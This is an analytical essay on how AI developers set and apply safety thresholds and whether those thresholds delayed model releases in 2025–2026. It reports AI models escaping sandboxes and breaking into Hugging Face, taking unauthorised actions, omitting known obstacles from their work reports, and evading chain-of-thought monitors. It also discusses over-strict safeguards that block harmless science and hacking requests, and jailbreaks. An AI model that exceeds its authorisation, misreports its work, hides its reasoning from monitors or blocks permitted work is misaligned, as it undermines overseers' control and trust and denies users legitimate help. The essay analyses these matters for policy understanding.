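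| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 | About 50,000 |

Moving from loose to middle stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each dangerous request stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only 0.9 more dangerous requests on average and blocks another 40,000 harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each dangerous request stopped.

Interrupting 44,000 people to stop the dangerous request is hard to justify if the request is for a scam email, but might be easy to justify if it is for a virus that could start a pandemic. No test can settle whether the interruptions are justified, because that requires a judgement about how much harm a missed request would cause and how much the lost work is worth.

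### A partly commercial choice

The company deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient has a reason to choose a looser setting than the public might want. It loses money when frustrated customers leave, whereas most of the harm from a request the safeguard misses would fall on people who aren't customers. But a visible failure can also cost the company money. After a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

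Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released models with safeguards that they considered too strict. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to an older model, according to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but scientists were likely to encounter such switches more often than most users. Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

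*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic chose what it called a "wider safety margin" in September, though with fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had made at launch. Two months later, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for hacking and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust.

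This is plausible, since a better classifier can make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and most blocks may have been mistakes. But a company could also reduce blocks by choosing a looser setting. In the invented example, moving from middle to loose would cut blocks by about 90% and let ten times as many dangerous requests through. To tell a better classifier from a looser setting, a reader needs to know both how many requests each version blocked and how each handled the same dangerous requests.

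In November, OpenAI instead tightened the default restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra and acknowledged that the new model was less useful for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the model's success rate at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine was 53.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Early versions were also easier to jailbreak. OpenAI also planned to limit the most permissive hacking settings to a smaller group of approved users. Commercial interests alone would probably have led to a different choice, although OpenAI had less to lose by disappointing security researchers than by disappointing everyone who writes code.

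### Time to detect and repair a failure

Since no safeguard works every time, companies also measure how quickly they notice a failure and stop it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in six days late and then set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. It estimated that the monitoring would add 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's new system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the models had escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point where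 they broke into Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI had built the system with the July incident in mind. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reported.

A fifteen-minute response is fast enough to interrupt a break-in that takes days, but too slow to stop a user from copying dangerous instructions as soon as they appear. Response time is therefore a good way to judge safeguards on a model's own actions, but not safeguards against people seeking dangerous information.

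Fixing a problem takes longer than reporting it. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. A week's delay does no harm to the public if the model is still unreleased, but after release the company has to decide whether to keep selling access while it works on a fix.

### Safety cases

Unlike figures such as these, a safety case is supposed to explain why a model is safe enough. It states a claim about risk, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In its September guidelines for such cases, OpenAI said developers should check that training does not reward cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, and keep records that a model can't alter. They should also use their strongest models to look for holes in the sandboxes. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning,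 not internal or public use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

On November 18, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said the new requirements slowed model releases. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. Safeguards that are enough in a sealed laboratory may therefore not be enough for the same model on a customer's computer.

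The assessment Apollo Research is carrying out at OpenAI has a similar structure. Apollo wants to know whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Zvi quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not encourage such behaviour, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Much depends on the last claim, because a clean record in tests and internal use would mean far less if a model could hide its reasoning. The evidence for that claim has also been getting weaker. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, although monitors that saw both its actions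 and its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power guard against this by examining the safety case themselves and rejecting it if the argument is weak. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make its arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

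### What each company treats as a pass

OpenAI required Astra's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" before release, and concluded on September 1, 2026 that they did, after weeks of strengthening and testing them. Anthropic required Fable 5's safeguards to be "robust enough for a general release", and decided that they were after months of work on classifiers it had not considered ready. Neither phrase includes a numerical threshold, such as a percentage or a number of hours.

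Google DeepMind bases its Critical Capability Levels on what a model can do without safeguards, so a model below those levels can pass without Google having to show that its safeguards would contain a critical danger. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, reached an alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active anyway.

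A published safeguard score does not necessarily show what score a model needed for release. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. OpenAI released both models. Astra may have needed the higher score because it is more capable, but an outsider cannot tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" whether 75% would have been enough.

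## How a definition can change a release date

Companies improve a model's safeguards until they decide the safeguards are good enough, so the pass mark helps determine how long the work takes. In an invented example, a company's safeguard at first misses 8% of dangerous requests, its engineers halve that rate every three weeks, and a rival will release a similar model in week seven. After t weeks, the safeguard misses 8% × 2^(−t/3) of dangerous requests.

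| Failure rate the company allows | Week the safeguard passes | Compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | One week ahead |
| 1% | 9 | Two weeks behind |
| 0.5% | 12 | Five weeks behind |

With any limit above about 1.6%, the company releases first. Halving the share of dangerous requests that get through takes three weeks each time, but each halving stops fewer additional requests than the last. Going from 8% to 4% stops another 40 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, while going from 1% to 0.5% stops another five. In week nine, a product manager could correctly argue that three more weeks would stop far fewer additional requests than the first three did. Whether stopping those five requests justifies a three-week delay depends on what the requests are for.

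Luck can also bring the date forward. Suppose the limit is 1% and the testers send 500 dangerous requests, so the safeguard passes if no more than five get through. In week six the true rate is still 2%, so on average ten would get through. But there is about a one in 15 chance that five or fewer will, and the company would then release the model three weeks early. The chance is higher if the company repeats the test until the safeguard passes.

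A strict limit delays a release only if the safeguards are the last thing to be ready. If the servers, pricing and documentation take eight weeks anyway, the 2% limit causes no delay, the 1% limit delays the release by one week and the 0.5% limit delays it by four.

### Five premises

The claim that a company's definition of "safe" delayed a release rests on five premises:

1. The company stated a standard.
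2. It applied the standard before the release.
3. The model failed, so the company released it later or to fewer people.
4. The company did not choose the standard to fit a date it already had in mind.
5. Nobody else would have imposed the same delay.

The best evidence that a company stated a standard is a document that predates the release decision and is specific enough that a model could fail to meet it. A company's later statement that a model fell short of "the bar" is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether the bar existed beforehand or where it was.

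To show that it applied the standard in time, the company would need dated test results for the version it released and a record that the decision-makers had seen them. A system card published on release day may describe tests that finished weeks earlier, but it does not necessarily show how they affected the decision. Evidence that the tests ended after the release, or covered a substantially different version, would weaken the claim that the company applied the standard in time.

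For a safety standard to have delayed or narrowed a release, a failed test must have changed the company's plan. An internal schedule with an earlier release date would be evidence of this, as would a contract promising access to more customers than received it. If the model came out on the planned day to the planned customers, the standard had neither effect, however strict its wording.

It is harder to show that the company did not fit the standard to the date. A company that set its wording before it had any results could not have tailored the wording to them. Loosening the wording after a failed test and releasing the model a week later would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the failure may have exposed a flaw in the test. In the invented example, one company might have required 2% all along, while another chose 2% in week five because it had heard about the rival. Both would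 publish the same figure on the same day, and an outsider could tell them apart only from internal messages or earlier drafts.

The last premise concerns other possible causes of a delay, such as a government request or a shortage of computing power. If officials would have held the model back until the same day anyway, a looser company standard would not have made the release earlier, even if the company applied its own standard sincerely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses costly decisions that Amodei offered as evidence of Anthropic's caution, including the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

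### Silent delays and missing dates

Companies do not have to announce that they have held a model back. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared. He said Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to start a race. Only the first reason was about whether the model was safe. Anthropic had not yet published its first safety policy, so there was no public standard to judge the model against.

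The delays that become public are probably not typical. A company has a reason to publicise a delay that makes it look careful, and no reason to announce that it avoided one by lowering its standard. It may also keep quiet about a delay because announcing it would reveal a weakness or let rivals learn about its schedule.

Even when a company announces a delay, outsiders need the original date to measure it. Anthropic publishes such dates for some of its safety work. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop a method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of people in its reward programme. It finished on October 6, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Companies seldom publish a comparable date for a model, which makes it hard to check Amodei's statement that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue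 or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, after they approve a Risk Report. The board and the trust must approve the report only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear.

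The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for a couple of months. Any one co-founder could block the move. However, after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, each co-founder had a stake worth more than $20 billion, including Amodei, who is one of the two people who decide whether a model is safe enough.

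OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, and its sole duty is to the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt releases. If the committee lacks that power and can only review how OpenAI's executives reached a decision, they can release a model over its objection. In its November account of its reviews, OpenAI says only that the advisory group may review decisions and the committee may oversee them, which does not settle whether the committee can halt a release.

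Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. Under its February 2025 framework, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Google has revised the framework twice since then and may have changed this arrangement.

### Clauses that can move the date

A company can change its own standard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but the policy doesn't require a waiting period. With the board's agreement, the company could loosen a requirement and release a model under the new wording the same day, although outsiders could see the change in the change log.

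OpenAI reviews its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal compliance, at least once every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This schedule does not prevent changes between reviews. The people who can propose updates include the company's top lawyer and its heads of safety systems and information security. OpenAI is also rewriting its main framework.

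Exceptions can have a similar effect. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months, so the public might learn of a weakened safeguard months after the release it affected. A company can also narrow the list of people a safeguard has to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in May 2025 the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to put an unguarded model in many people's hands. The argument is reasonable for those threats, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

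The clauses about competitors matter most in a close race. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI has also promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Suppose the rival releases its model in week seven with poor safeguards. A company with a 1% limit has reached about 1.6% by then. If it relaxes the limit to that figure, it can release its model at once instead of waiting until week nine. A company with a 0.5% limit would save five weeks by doing the same. The company itself judges whether overall risk would increase.

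Unlike OpenAI, which starts with a promise and may relax it, Anthropic makes no general promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations. It commits to delays only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Does the policy commit Anthropic to a delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
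| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Yes, until Anthropic matches their overall protection |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close and at least one competitor has weak or unknown protections | No |

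The last situation is inferred from the others, and it may be the most common. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it is far ahead. It will also struggle to show that every competitor has strong protections, because companies keep many details secret.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less precise. The company wrote that its use of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

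Anthropic's commitments may already apply, since it told investors in November that it had met this threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. An outsider would have needed to read the prospectus to work out whether Anthropic had promised to delay its next model.

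When Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause, a board member wrote that the company preferred a more flexible response to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor reported. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. A binding pledge prevents a company from making an exception when a rival's launch is a week away, whether that exception would be wise or a mistake. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept such a pledge, whereas under a flexible policy they have to judge whether its reasons were good.

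A flexible policy also lets a company delay a release when the policy doesn't require it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, which shows that a company can slow down by choice. Such a pause is evidence that a definition of "safe" affected the release date only if the company says what a model or its safeguards must achieve before the pause ends.

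### Training, staff use and general release

A standard can delay sales, research or both, depending on when the company applies it. If a model fails the standard just before general release, the company loses sales, but its employees may still be able to use the model to build the next one. If failing the standard stops training, the company also loses research time, and every model that depends on that run may be late. Outsiders are also less likely to notice this delay, because companies usually haven't announced a release date by then.

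OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, and in August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused any work on Astra that did not meet them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, that work could have continued during testing. A rule for handling unclear evidence can therefore change a release date as much as the threshold itself can.

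Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their training runs for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. If OpenAI sticks to this, the requirements will determine when training resumes, but a deadline for resuming work would give its staff a reason to settle for whatever they can finish by then.

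In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews at three stages, each with different tests. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Alignment matters more once employees, and later customers, connect the model to their own files and accounts. A model that sometimes ignores its instructions might therefore pass the research review and then, without changing, fail the review for staff use.

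Staff use can also change the standard for general release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the experimental model the company withdrew from its employees in July had shown new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company then built new tests from those failures. A model waiting for release then might have to pass a harder test than its developers had planned for. So a change of standard shortly before a release does not always mean the company is trying to meet a date.

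Anthropic's policy puts less weight on the period before employees use a model. If the company determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Employees may therefore have used the model for weeks before the public learns about those risks. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, but Nathan Calvin, in criticisms relayed by Mowshowitz, objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal use.

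In late November, Anthropic tightened the safety and security requirements for training its next generation of models and moved the start of training from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are so close together. The release may be delayed by less than that, because a company can shorten later work. Without a planned release date to compare with, nobody outside Anthropic will be able to tell how much later the model came out as a result.

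## Releases that companies held back by their own standard

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced at least twice that they were withholding a model from the public because the model or its safeguards fell short of the company's own standard. In these cases, neither company cited a published limit that the model had missed, so the evidence comes mostly from what the company did during the wait and what it released afterwards.

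### OpenAI's open-weight model

On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed the release of the company's first open-weight model in years, which anyone would have been able to download and run on their own computer. The launch had been days away. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of the American news site's report.

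Altman's main point was that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without OpenAI's classifiers or monitoring, so the company has to rely mainly on the model lacking dangerous abilities.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss model on August 5, 2025, after a 25-day delay. Before the release, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that even these fell short of its threshold for High capability.

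This delay is fairly good evidence that a safety concern moved a release date, since OpenAI had planned to launch the following week and ran tests that matched its stated reason. But safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had already delayed the model by a month in June, when Altman said only that the company had achieved something unexpected and rather amazing. In July Aidan Clark, who led the team, said OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect, which presumably included quality.

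Competition is another possible explanation for the delay. Earlier on July 11, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, an open model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI wanted its own model to be the best open one available, so it had a reason to keep working on it. But OpenAI would have had only a few hours to react, and neither Altman nor Clark linked the delay to Kimi K2. The delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue because it was giving the model away.

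### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Giving defenders a head start helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because an attacker who later gets the same model can't exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired in their software. The benefit depends on defenders making repairs quickly and on attackers not getting the model in the meantime. But an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's delays.

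According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If those dates are right, Anthropic had been holding the model back for about two months before the public heard about it. The wait presumably ended with the general release of Fable 5, after months of work on its classifiers.

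The current version of Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for hacking, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the company ended the delay too soon.

Companies may also have other reasons to limit a release. Serving a few selected organisations takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers, so a company short of computing power might choose a limited release anyway. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. Tech Trenches compares the announcement with OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release all of GPT-2, an early language model built by a research team that Amodei led.

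Safety concerns best explain Anthropic's delay, although a shortage of computing power may have made the decision easier. The shortage could explain the whole period, but then Anthropic would have had less reason to spend months on classifiers and to launch Fable 5 with settings so strict that they annoyed scientists. A desire for publicity cannot explain the first two months, when the delay was secret. Government pressure is a less likely cause because the administration's request to restrict GPT-5.6 came in June, months after Anthropic began to wait.

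### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its authorisation and reported poorly on its work, not because it had a dangerous ability. CBS News quoted Jain as saying that OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Under OpenAI's procedures, its leaders make the final decision.

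Jain did not say what standard the model had to meet, but OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment. If OpenAI's rule was that a new model should behave at least as well as the one already on sale, outsiders could check whether the company followed it in future.

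OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. Before releasing the replacement, the company expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and restricted the most permissive hacking settings.

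It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that Jain named. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, a model might fail to reach a customer's database, finish the rest of the task and not mention that it never checked the data.

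If the earlier reports about GPT-6.1 Astra are right, GPT-6.2 Astra probably stayed within its authorisation better than GPT-6.1 did. But GPT-6.2's reporting was worse than GPT-6 Astra's in at least one respect, and this weakness is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. Although the fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, the comparison with GPT-6 does not show whether OpenAI had improved the model enough to meet the September standard or had accepted a weakness it would have rejected in September.

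Several other things might have led OpenAI to the same decision:

- **Lost training time.** OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November account of its safety reviews. This would have made it hard to repair GPT-6.1 Astra that week, but it explains only a few of the 50 days.
- **Legal exposure.** If a customer's agent enters a computer system without permission, OpenAI could face lawsuits as well as bad press. The legal risk and the safety concern come from the same fault, so they are difficult to separate.
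- **Politics and publicity.** The announcement came the day before executives from OpenAI and other AI companies were due to meet President Trump, and a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two federal agencies' websites. It was a convenient time to look careful. But Trump was dismissing calls for stronger guardrails, and The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so it may not have been a planned announcement.
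- **Money.** OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but it had put off its stock market listing until 2027, as Bloomberg reported in November. Investors might have wanted a new product or wanted to avoid another incident, so it is hard to say which way this would have pushed the company.

At its DevDay conference, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI upgraded its smaller Sol model to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. The company therefore held back one model rather than a whole generation, and having other products to sell made that decision cheaper. It is still the clearest case of a company judging a model nearly ready for the public and then rejecting it because of how it behaved.

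### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 in response to dangers inside the company, but the pauses did not directly keep a finished model from customers. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated its training systems more thoroughly and tightened their network controls. One large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

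OpenAI could restrict training and prepare a launch at the same time because it applied different safeguards to each. It wrote that its tests after the break-in suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The models had been running without all of those protections. In September, OpenAI changed its research environment again and resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

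These pauses may still have delayed later releases, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI had not announced a launch date for GPT-6 Astra before the August pause.

Anthropic also paused training that summer, stopping work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, according to Fortune, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

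Criteria of this kind are useful because they make it harder to end a pause out of impatience. Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided whether its teams had met them, but its staff at least knew what they had to achieve.

### Anthropic's three delays

On November 30, 2026, Amodei described three delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, only one of which concerned releasing models to the public.

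| What Anthropic delayed | Reason given | Condition for ending the delay |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require | Better classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Limited use during this work |
| Pretraining of the next model, by at least six weeks | Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment | Satisfactory progress by January 2027 |

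Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. A model that starts pretraining in January still needs further training and tests before anyone can buy access to it. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, so Anthropic could lift its hold on other releases before January or keep it in place long afterwards.

Many press accounts conflated the delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in the model's release but then gave the details of the training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks to develop better safeguards. But in the essay Johnson quotes, Amodei treats the hold on releases and the limits on staff use as separate measures.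 Eadicicco, by contrast, distinguished the paused releases from the later start of training.

The hold on general releases bears most directly on whether a company's definition of "safe" affects a release date. Amodei named a specific failing in the safeguards and said that Anthropic had delayed some launches because of it. Three weeks earlier, though, the company had released Fable 5.2 with far fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. These decisions can be consistent, since a classifier that is adequate for one model may not be for a more capable one. To check this, outsiders would need to know which models Anthropic was holding back, when it had planned to release them and how well their classifiers had to perform.

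Anthropic also had a legal and commercial reason to improve its classifiers. The government had already restricted Fable 5 after a jailbreak, and a similar failure could lead to another suspension. Even a company that cared only about revenue might have waited, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from Anthropic's own standard rather than fear of government action.

The date of the training delay is better supported. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in its share prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches doubts much of Anthropic's account but accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

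The timing also rules out some explanations. Nolan reported that rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption spread on the weekend before Amodei's essay, but the company had disclosed the training delay a month earlier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The share price after the listing can't have caused the decision either. Publicity might explain why Amodei presented the delay as safety news in November, but not why Anthropic decided on it before October 26.

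The coming listing could still have mattered, because a theft of model weights shortly before trading began would have been disastrous for the sale. Investors' interests and the stated safety reason therefore supported the same decision. Computing power may also have mattered. Mathur reported that Anthropic was setting up highly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. If those clusters were late, training had to wait, which could be described as either a security requirement or an ordinary construction delay.

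Anthropic put a lot of effort into security and alignment. It said it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Still, moving senior people away from building new models is a sacrifice, which makes it less likely that the delay was only for show.

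### What the waits cost

The autumn of 2026 gives some idea of what a company risks by waiting, because its rivals kept releasing models:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October | Google begins releasing its Gemini 4 models |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
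| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Amodei describes Anthropic's delays |

OpenAI spent seven weeks without its planned upgrade while Google and Anthropic released new models, but it does not seem to have fallen behind technically. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI may have lost sales during the delay, but GPT-6 Astra was still available and was less than a month old when the delay began.

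Google's releases are also a problem for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collected hostile reactions to Amodei's essay, reports that Google said Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead over rivals.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so no one can tell how much of the rise came from Amodei's announcement. But if investors reward a decision that loses a company revenue, the lost revenue is weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

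Critics doubt that the training delay improves safety much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents estimates by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, so the next model may be better when training starts.

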